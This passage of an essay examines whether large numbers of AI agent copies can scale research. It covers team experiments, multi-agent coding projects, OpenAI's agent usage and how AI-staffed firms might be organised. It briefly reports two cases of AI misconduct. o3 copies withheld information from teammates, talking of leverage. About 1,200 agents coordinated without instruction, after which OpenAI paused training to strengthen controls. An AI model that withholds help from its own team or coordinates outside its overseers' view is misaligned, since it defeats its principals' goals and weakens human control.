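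The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the conclusion of Hong and Page's theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so we can learn little about real groups from it. She also gave a counterexample to the published theorem, though an extra assumption rules it out. In her view, their computer simulations showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

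Thompson's criticism undermines the theorem as evidence about human teams, but not the simpler point that solvers with identical fixed rules get stuck in the same places. Language models do not follow such fixed rules, because they pick each token partly at random. If the benefit comes from randomness, identical copies could get some of it. The repeated methods in ResearchGym suggest that this randomness often changes the wording more than the idea.

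### Whether clones count as researchers

The forum post *rebooting the singularity* discusses a paper its author wrote with Tom Davidson. A reader objected in the comments that running two AI systems is not like hiring two researchers, because each human researcher brings new ideas, training and experience, while each AI is an identical clone.

The reply was that copies would work on different tasks rather than all trying to improve one answer. It gave the example of copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies would bring no new background, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers already do. A laboratory that hired people instead would have to accept weaker candidates as it grew. The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. In the reader's view, a company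 staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with her blind spots and biases built into everything it did.

A calculation supports part of the reply. Suppose a thousand copies each do a different task, with a 90% chance of success. On average, 900 tasks succeed whether or not the copies' errors are correlated, but correlation makes the total less predictable. With independent errors, the total typically differs from 900 by about 9, and with a correlation of 0.1, by about 95. If the errors were perfectly correlated, there would be a 10% chance that all thousand tasks failed.

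Copies can therefore count fully as researchers when somebody has already divided the work into separate tasks, but they count for much less when they choose what to study or check each other's conclusions, because they are then all answering the same question. The objection is strongest for a laboratory that also leaves those decisions to the copies.

### Ways to make copies differ

The easiest way to make copies differ is to give them different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five reworded versions. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could have been chance.

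Giving copies different material to work from seems more promising. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), one model received profiles of 24 researchers and suggested a research direction for each. Merging near-duplicates left 22 distinct directions, though some of this variety arose because the researchers worked in three areas of AI. In *Nova* (2024), a model planned its own literature searches to find papers that would make its ideas more varied. It produced 3.4 times as many unique new ideas as the same approach without planned searches. Agents that have spent weeks on different projects would also have different working texts, but neither experiment tested histories that long.

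A laboratory could also use different base models, but the measured gains are small. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which models proposed hypotheses to extend materials science papers. Ten hypotheses from one model were equivalent to 2.9 distinct ones, while ten hypotheses from ten different models were equivalent to only 3.6. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, two models with the same basic architecture agreed on their errors about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for factors such as company and accuracy, which is a modest difference given the average agreement of 42%.

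Fine-tuning trains copies further on different material, which changes their weights. Trammell accepts that today's copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size, but he expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to reshape than brains. He offers no measurements of this. Fine-tuning would also make it harder for copies to share what they learn.

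## Experiments with teams of cooperating agents

Copies that vote on a question or work on separate tasks hardly need to communicate. On a large research project, agents would have to divide the work, pass on results and combine them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of this kind with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (This is not the Kim who studied shared mistakes.) In the revised version of April 2026, teams performed between 80.8% better and 70.0% worse than a single agent, depending on the task and the team's structure.

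### Ways to organise a team

Suppose the task is to find out why a company's profits fell. A single agent searches the news, reads the company's filings and works out an answer, one step after another. Kim and colleagues compared this with four kinds of team, usually with three working agents:

1. Independent agents each work on the whole question without any contact, and a final step puts their answers together.
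2. A coordinator splits the question into parts and gives one to each agent. It checks their reports, sends out new instructions for up to five rounds, and then writes the answer.
3. Peer-to-peer agents have no coordinator. Each works on the question, sends its findings to all the others and revises its answer in light of theirs. After three rounds, they settle on a common answer.
4. A mixed team has a coordinator, but its members can also message each other directly.

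The independent teams in this study were weaker than they needed to be because the final step only joined the agents' answers together, without comparing them or taking a vote. The results therefore provide little evidence about majority voting or verifiers.

Communication takes up much of a team's work. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 11.4 turns in total, peer-to-peer teams 26.1, teams with a coordinator 27.7 and mixed teams 44.3.

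### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, structure and test, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools and task instructions. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

| Test | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with coordinator |
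|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
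| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs, including training models) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

On the financial questions, the score rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team, a relative gain of 80.8%. In Minecraft, it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Peer-to-peer teams scored 34.7% on web research and 66.4% on office tasks, slightly better than single agents. Across all the tests and team structures, teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than a single agent.

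The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent researched news and regulation, another read filings, and a third assessed the company's operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the sources one at a time and covered fewer of them.

In Minecraft, a single agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

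### Splitting a fixed budget

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same token budget, about 4,800 per task on average. Splitting such a budget does little harm if the parts of a task are independent. For example, if a task has twelve independent steps of 300 tokens each, three agents with 1,600 tokens each can do four steps each. Each agent uses 1,200 tokens and has 400 left for messages.

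If each step needs the result of the one before, the agents can only take turns, which saves no time. Each agent runs out of tokens after five steps, so the team has to hand the work over twice. At each handover, one agent writes down where things stand and the next one reads it. If this takes 700 tokens each time, the total rises to 5,000 and the team exceeds its budget. A single agent would have finished with 1,200 tokens to spare for checking. The handover notes can also leave out something that a later step needs, whereas a single agent still has its earlier work in its working text.

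Larger teams have even less left for the task itself. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns:

turns = 2.72 × (agents + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, the formula gives 157 turns. A budget of 4,800 tokens would then allow about 31 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for a single agent. However, the formula is based on much smaller teams, and a laboratory could increase the budget as it added agents.

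It is also doubtful that the budgets were equal. The settings allowed a single agent 10 steps, but a team with a coordinator could take up to 45 (three agents, five rounds, three steps per round). Single agents and these teams had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. If the teams used more computation, part of their gain on the financial questions may have come from that, and their losses elsewhere look worse.

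### When one agent is already good

A single agent that already solves most of a set of tasks leaves a team little room to improve. Kim and colleagues put the limit at about 45%, beyond which adding agents lowers the score. In their statistical model, the benefit of more agents is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

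The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be much higher or lower. The second number is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same test (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant shows only that teams score higher where single agents score higher, although Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding.

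The individual tests don't follow the rule closely either. Peer-to-peer teams did better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents scored well above 45%, while teams with a coordinator did worse on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored below it. In Minecraft, the order of the steps explains the teams' loss at least as well as the single agents' high score does.

Results from three newer models give the idea some support. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. If this pattern holds, teams will become unnecessary for more tasks as models improve, and they will be most useful for problems that a single agent usually fails to solve, which include many research problems.

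The statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. Measures such as message density and overlap between agents therefore add very little. Kim and colleagues report that the full model predicts the best structure for 87% of combinations that were not used to fit it, but these combinations came from tests that had also supplied the data for fitting. For each of the three newer AI models, it predicted that a mixed team would do best, but another structure did better.

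### Errors and checking

Kim and colleagues report that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. They estimated these factors from records of the runs, as a measure of the extra work caused by failures between agents. The share of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and it could not have risen 17-fold because single agents already fail on about half the tasks. Error amplification also did not predict a team's score by itself once the statistical model accounted for the team's other features.

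A coordinator seems to catch some mistakes. The rate at which agents failed to use facts they had already established was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. But more communication channels create more misunderstandings. Failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in mixed teams and 1.8% in teams with only a coordinator.

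The coordinator does not have to be the strongest model. In teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, strong workers under a weak coordinator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong coordinator. This was true for all three companies. The tests covered only web research, and most of the mixed teams did much worse than a team of only the stronger model.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics problem that illustrates what can happen without a checker. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 make a certain polynomial divisible by 5, a task a single agent could have done in a few lines by testing all five. They tested 0 and 1 correctly. Then one agent tested 2 in the wrong polynomial, the others accepted the result, and nobody tested 3 or 4. The team answered that only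 0 works, but 4 does too. By the last round, one agent was discussing a different polynomial.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted 14 ways teams fail into three groups: poor specification of the work, agents working at cross purposes, and failures of checking. The needless jobs in the Minecraft team fit the first group, and the missed answer fits the third. The catalogue is useful for diagnosing a team, but we can't infer from the number of failure types how often teams fail or whether a single agent would have done better.

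### Adding more agents

Early work was more optimistic about large teams. A 2024 paper was titled *More Agents Is All You Need*, and Kim and colleagues cite a result in which five agents scored 89% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Such gains are easiest when agents answer once and then vote, because some of their mistakes cancel out. When agents act over many steps, the next step can build on a mistake instead.

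Qian and colleagues used far more agents, hundreds or thousands, in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*. According to Li and colleagues, they linked the agents in a network and had each pass information only to its neighbours, which kept the texts they worked with short. Performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Even this favourable result therefore gives no reason to expect a million agents to do much better than a few thousand.

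Li and colleagues tested one to eight copies of the same model in a shared conversation, mostly on exam questions. Each copy had an invented personality, set of beliefs and field of expertise. For three rounds, the copies took turns reading everything written so far and replying, and then the first copy wrote the final answer. The total reading grew with the square of the number of copies, so the larger teams used far more computation.

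Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got worse as the team grew. Larger models often improved at first and then declined. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two copies, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. Li and colleagues padded the conversations in this test to the same length, so longer conversations cannot explain the decline. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in formal logic fell from 58.8% with one copy to 25.5% with eight.

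These percentages come from only 17 questions per subject, each asked three times. The decline in algebra from four copies to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51, which could easily be chance. The decline in formal logic is 17 answers out of 51, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues describe a rise followed by a decline as a general law, but Llama's scores in philosophy don't fit it. They fell from 94.1% with one copy to 60.8% with four, then rose to 74.5% with eight.

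Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one agent to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents worked peer to peer. Copies of one model have a small effective team size on a single question, which may be one reason later members add so little.

### Sharing information between copies

A team can gain more from extra agents if each agent has its own work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with a game for ten copies of one model. The copies start with 100 different pieces of information divided among them. Each copy always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. In every round, a copy can ask the others for pieces, send them pieces and submit finished tasks. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps it. Every copy is instructed to maximise the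 group's total revenue.

The best strategy is to request everything needed, answer every request and submit as soon as possible. A task then takes two rounds, so ten copies with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program following this strategy finished 204. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 161, OpenAI's o3-mini 103, and OpenAI's more capable o3 only 34.

Yadav and colleagues automated each side of the exchange in turn to find out why. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them and submit tasks, it reached 15%. Its working notes often mentioned leverage and bargaining chips, though the game had no trading. The result is less clear for o3-mini, which scored 17% with automatic requests but 50% when it made its own. The large number of automatic requests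 may itself have been a problem.

The o3 result is evidence against the expectation that a "copy clan" with a common goal will cooperate almost automatically. All ten copies had the same weights and instructions, and they still withheld information. But the game also showed each copy the others' revenue, which may have made it look like a contest. Hiding this and other shared information raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49%. Spelling out the best strategy doubled GPT-5-mini's output, and a bonus for sharing worth 10% of a task nearly tripled o3's. A laboratory could probably prevent much of this failure to cooperate through instructions or training.

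When Yadav and colleagues doubled the team from 10 copies of o3-mini to 20, output rose from 103 tasks to 187, a 9% fall in output per copy. As a share of the maximum possible, output fell from 50% to 47%. They report that efficiency fell by half, from 95.4% to 46.8%, but the first figure is the share of ready tasks that the copies submitted, while the second matches output as a share of the maximum.

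An increase from 103 to 187 implies a parallelization exponent (λ) of about 0.86. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output rose by nearly the same proportion, from 161 to 293, while DeepSeek-R1's did not rise. The median model produced 1.8 times as much with twice as many copies. Exponents near 0.86 are high compared with most estimates for human research, but every new copy brought two new tasks, so the team could not run out of useful work or duplicate it. The game therefore measures only the output a team loses by having to exchange information.

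### How closely the tasks resemble research

The table brings the main comparisons together.

| Study and task | Agents | Was compute matched? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, financial analysis | 1, or 3 with a coordinator | Reportedly, but the team probably used more | 34.9% to 63.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, Minecraft | 1, or 3 working independently | Reportedly | 56.8% to 17.0% |
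| Li and colleagues, formal logic, Llama-3.1-70B | 1 to 8 | No, larger teams used more | 58.8% to 25.5% |
| Li and colleagues, abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B | 2, 4 and 8 | No, only the length of the text | 60.8%, 72.5% and 64.7% |
| Yadav and colleagues, sharing information, o3-mini | 10 to 20 | No, twice the copies for the same number of rounds | 103 to 187 tasks |

Most of these tasks are very different from research. Exam questions have known answers, and the information game requires no discoveries. The software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and the command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench, some of which involve training models, are the closest to AI research. Teams with a coordinator did worse than single agents on both benchmarks. But Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each, so the result for any one model and team structure is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

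The budgets were also tiny, at 4,800 tokens, or at most 5% of what GPT-5 typically uses on one-hour software tasks. Even a short exchange of messages takes up a large part of such a budget, but in a project that runs for weeks, a ten-line message could save another agent days of work.

Kim and colleagues test whether it is better to split a given number of tokens among several agents or to let one agent use them all, but a laboratory that could run a million copies would care more about whether more copies bring a result sooner, even if they use more tokens in total. Only the information game fixes the time and lets the computation grow, and in that game most models got much more done with a larger team.

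Research includes both kinds of work that Kim and colleagues compared. Reviewing separate bodies of literature or testing twenty unrelated changes to a training method resembles the financial questions. Tracing a bug through a program, or planning an experiment around the last one's result, is more like crafting in Minecraft. Extra agents should help with the first kind and mostly hinder the second, so the benefit to a whole project depends on how much of it can be split among them. Trammell's proposed test, in which larger and larger groups work on one research problem for a fixed time, would measure this benefit directly. None of these three studies includes such a test, and the largest team in any of them had 20 agents.

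## What large numbers of agents have produced in practice

AI companies have run much larger teams of agents on real projects than researchers have in controlled experiments. These projects have used up to about 2,000 agents at once and had budgets of billions of tokens. They show that many agents can build something large together, but are weaker evidence of how much each extra agent adds, because the companies rarely tried the same project with fewer agents. Also, most of the accounts come from companies that sell AI models or coding tools.

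### Searching the web in parallel

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A lead agent plans the search, usually starts three to five agents to search in parallel, and combines their findings. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

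The team probably also used much more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a web-research test, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra tokens, although several agents together can also read more than one agent's context window can hold.

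Early versions started as many as 50 agents for simple questions. When the topic was a semiconductor shortage, one agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025. The developers then taught the lead agent to give each of the other agents a goal and clear boundaries. At the time, they considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents because less of it can be done in parallel than research.

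### Sixteen agents writing a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks in early 2026 and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system kernel for three types of processor.

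No agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, and the version-control software stopped two agents from claiming the same one. Carlini did not direct the agents while they worked, but he put most of his effort into the tests they used to find what was still wrong.

As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling Linux, however, was a single large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 of them did not help. Carlini had to divide the work for them by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC and only the rest with the new one. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

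The agents wrote 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. If all 16 ran for the full two weeks, each wrote about 7 tokens a second, far fewer than the 50 to 80 that large models usually generate. They presumably spent much of their time running tests and waiting for results.

The compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. It also still needs GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining problems and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. More copies of the same model would probably not have overcome those limits.

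### A browser by up to 2,000 agents

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used far more agents to build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* explains that in the first design, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in one shared file. Agents locked the file for too long or forgot to unlock it, and 20 of them got as much done as two or three. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* says the 20 agents got as much done as one to three, which implies a parallelization exponent (λ) between 0 and 0.37. Carlini's agents avoided the locking problem, perhaps because each task had its own file. Cursor's agents also tended to make small, safe changes, so none of them took on the hard parts.

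Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, then gave the agents different jobs. Planners divided the work and could pass parts of it to further planners. Each worker did one task on its own copy of the code, reported back and never talked to other workers. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Hundreds of agents compiling at once also slowed the work by overloading the machine's disks. In a later run, splitting the code into smaller independent parts let the agents work several times faster.

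*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an interview with Lin, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. The system ran for a week without human intervention and made up to about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. But the project had nearly 30,000 commits in total, so even if the agents made all of them that week, they averaged fewer than 180 an hour.

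Two days after Cursor announced the browser in January 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) objected that the browser did not compile. The blogger checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Lin had deliberately allowed some errors. When he required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. He found that the number of errors stayed small and steady if the agents kept working, but such code needs a final round of repairs before anyone can rely on it.

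A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow, and JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was switched off. Cursor never intended the browser for everyday use.

The blogger then spent three days building a simpler browser with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 20,000 lines, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. Willison had expected such a project to need a sophisticated team of agents and millions of lines of code, but he judged the result "a very solid basic renderer". A skilled engineer steered the single agent and aimed for much less, so the comparison is not a fair test of team size. It does show that displaying simple pages takes only a small fraction of the code that Cursor's agents wrote.

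### Translating Bun into Rust

The clearest practical result is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The agents, many of them running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, took 11 days. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

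Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, the agents were undoing each other's changes. He banned the commands responsible and later split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. Two other agents reviewed every change without seeing the author's reasoning, under instructions to assume the change was wrong.

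At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, the million lines added in the port would have taken about 13 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days, after which nothing compiled. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into getting Bun's commands and tests to work and cleaning up the code. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When he found a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the process that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

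Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs of the Rust version. Andrew Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but his technical objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) is fair. Bun's tests had missed many bugs in the Zig version, so passing the same tests is weak evidence that a million lines of new code are sound when no person has reviewed them.

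Rust's compiler catches some of the bugs that the tests missed, but it cannot check code marked "unsafe", and Sumner left reducing such code for later. The AI reviewers also caught real bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice, but reviewers that run on the same model as the author may overlook the same mistakes.

The table compares the projects.

| Project | Agents | Time | What people did | Result |
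|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web research | One leader, usually with 3 to 5 others | Minutes | Wrote the instructions and asked the question | 90.2% better than one agent on an internal test |
| Compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Designed the tests and made the work divisible | Builds Linux, but produces inefficient programs |
| Cursor's browser | Up to about 2,000 | About a week for the main run | Designed the team and its instructions | Displays real pages slowly, without JavaScript |
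| Simpler browser | 1 | Three days | Steered the agent | Displays basic pages |
| Bun in Rust | 64 in the main translation | 11 days | Set the rules and monitored the work | In use in Claude Code |

All the software projects had something to measure progress against, which a new research question usually lacks. The compiler had GCC, the browsers had the published web standards, and Bun had its old version and a test suite with a million checks.

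### Agents in OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours, or one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The investor Tunguz (2026) gives the figure as 3.14 and adds that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel. OpenAI mentions four or more agents only as an example of highly concurrent work. Its counts also use each day's peak and include agents started by other agents, so someone who reached four may have done so only briefly. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth of computation a day at customer prices, while the top tenth each use more than $7,000 worth, so the typical researcher probably gets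 less than the average of 25 hours.

Even with several thousand researchers, this would be a tiny workforce compared with the 1.5 million digital workers that a tenth of OpenAI's projected computing power could supply. The number of copies that could run therefore doesn't seem to limit how many agents researchers use. One possible limit is the human attention that agents need. OpenAI says its system has reached the level of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with an unclear outcome.

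Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The best sign of practical benefit may be that researchers now ask colleagues for less help with technical problems. One team has stopped holding sessions for such questions, which frees its time for other work.

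Large numbers of agents can also cause new problems. METR found that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents had coordinated without being instructed to. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls.

### Why activity grows faster than results

Lines of code, commits and running hours are the easiest things to count. Cursor reports that AI edits per developer nearly tripled from the first week of January 2026 and that the typical proposed change more than doubled in size. The tracking site Amplifying estimates that Cursor's software signed 376,000 public commits in the week ending 25 October. These figures don't measure how much useful software the agents produced.

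People may also be checking less of this work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* reports that the share of Cursor's users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Agents can also spend a lot of time on the wrong things. When Lin's instructions to implement web standards were too vague, his agents worked on features that few pages use.

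Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out how much extra research the extra code represents. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing else. In a standard economic model, the researcher's total useful output then rises by:

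researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

With eight times the code and a share of one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This result hardly depends on how well code can replace a researcher's other work. If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers spend less time coding when AI speeds it up. To have produced eight times the code, they must then write it 23 times as fast, which frees many hours for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they spend 83% of their time on it but write it only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91.

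Other assumptions matter more, as the table shows. The last two rows apply Kwa's formula to other shares of coding time.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Coding took half the time and all code is equally useful | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up important code much less than routine code | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Coding took 30% of the time, all code equally useful | 1.9 |
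| Coding took 70% of the time, all code equally useful | 4.3 |

The figure of 1.83 comes from only ten developers in an early-2025 METR trial, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Some of the new code may also be of little value. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have generated tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that is best for their research, but they may write more code because it has become more fun. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In the same METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

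But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

To account for limited computing power, Kwa cites a rough formula from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of AI progress is proportional to researcher uplift to the power 0.55 when computing power is fixed. An uplift of 2.8 then makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress. If AI code is as wordy as in the third row of the table, eight times the code makes progress only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

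## How a firm staffed by copies would be organised

Cursor's browser project had about 2,000 agents at its peak, and one engineer worked out by trial and error which should plan and which should write code. A million copies would need a more permanent arrangement for assigning work, checking it and deciding who gets the chips. Human firms do this with contracts, managers and pay, but economists' explanations of why firms rely on each of these assume that workers can't be copied.

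### What a firm is for

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, since a business could buy every task from outside contractors. He answered that using the market costs money. A business has to find a contractor, agree on a price and enforce the contract, whereas it can simply tell an employee what to do. Running a firm also has costs, and they rise as it grows. A firm should therefore expand until doing one more task in-house costs as much as buying it.

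In *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies this theory to companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. He expects coordination inside a firm to become much cheaper, and firms to grow much larger, because identical copies could send each other their internal states instead of memos. He is only 25% sure that his overall picture is roughly right.

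But copies would also make it cheaper to buy from other firms. An AI buyer could negotiate with a thousand suppliers in an afternoon. Suppose that coordinating a task costs $100 inside the firm and $120 outside. If copies reduce these costs to $10 and $5, the firm should outsource the task, even though managing it in-house has become ten times cheaper. Patel's conclusion requires the inside cost to be lower than the outside cost for more tasks than it is now. Copies of one model have the advantage that they can exchange internal states, but copies at two companies that rent the same model could do that too, if the companies trusted each other.

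### Managers who know no more than their staff

Firms have managers partly because experts are scarce. In Garicano's theory, from *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), production workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to specialists, so not everyone has to learn everything. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early studies of real firms have confirmed many of the theory's implications.

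Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a model of this kind. A worker can solve a share z of the problems that come up. Each request for help takes an expert a fraction h of the time that a worker spends on one problem, so:

workers per expert = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

Suppose workers can solve 80% of problems themselves (z), and helping with one problem takes an expert 10% of the time a worker spends on it (h). One expert can then help 50 workers. If the expert can solve 95% of problems, the team solves 47.5 out of every 50. Working separately, the same 51 people would solve about 41 in that time. But if all 51 are copies of the same worker, the copy acting as the expert knows nothing that the others don't. The other 50 still solve 40 problems, and the firm loses the 0.8 that the last copy would have solved as a worker. Ide and Talamàs conclude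 that no firm would use the same AI in both layers.

Managers have other uses, though. Cursor's planners kept the workers from interfering with each other, which doesn't require more knowledge than the workers have. Differences in knowledge would also return if a firm used models of different sizes. Suppose a small model uses 1 unit of computing power per problem and solves 80% of them, while a large one uses 20 units and solves 95%, including everything the small one can. Sending every problem to the large model uses 20 units per problem. Trying the small one first and passing on its failures uses an average of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, as long as the firm can tell when the small model has failed. This is Garicano's hierarchy again, with computing power in place of years of study. Ide and Talamàs similarly find that a weaker AI can stay in use alongside a stronger one only if it needs much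 less computing power.

### Copying the boss

Patel's most radical proposal is to copy the chief executive. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, so the company has about 30,000 middle managers. An AI chief executive could put a copy of itself in each of those posts, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. A central version would learn from everything the copies saw, and the company would act on a single vision.

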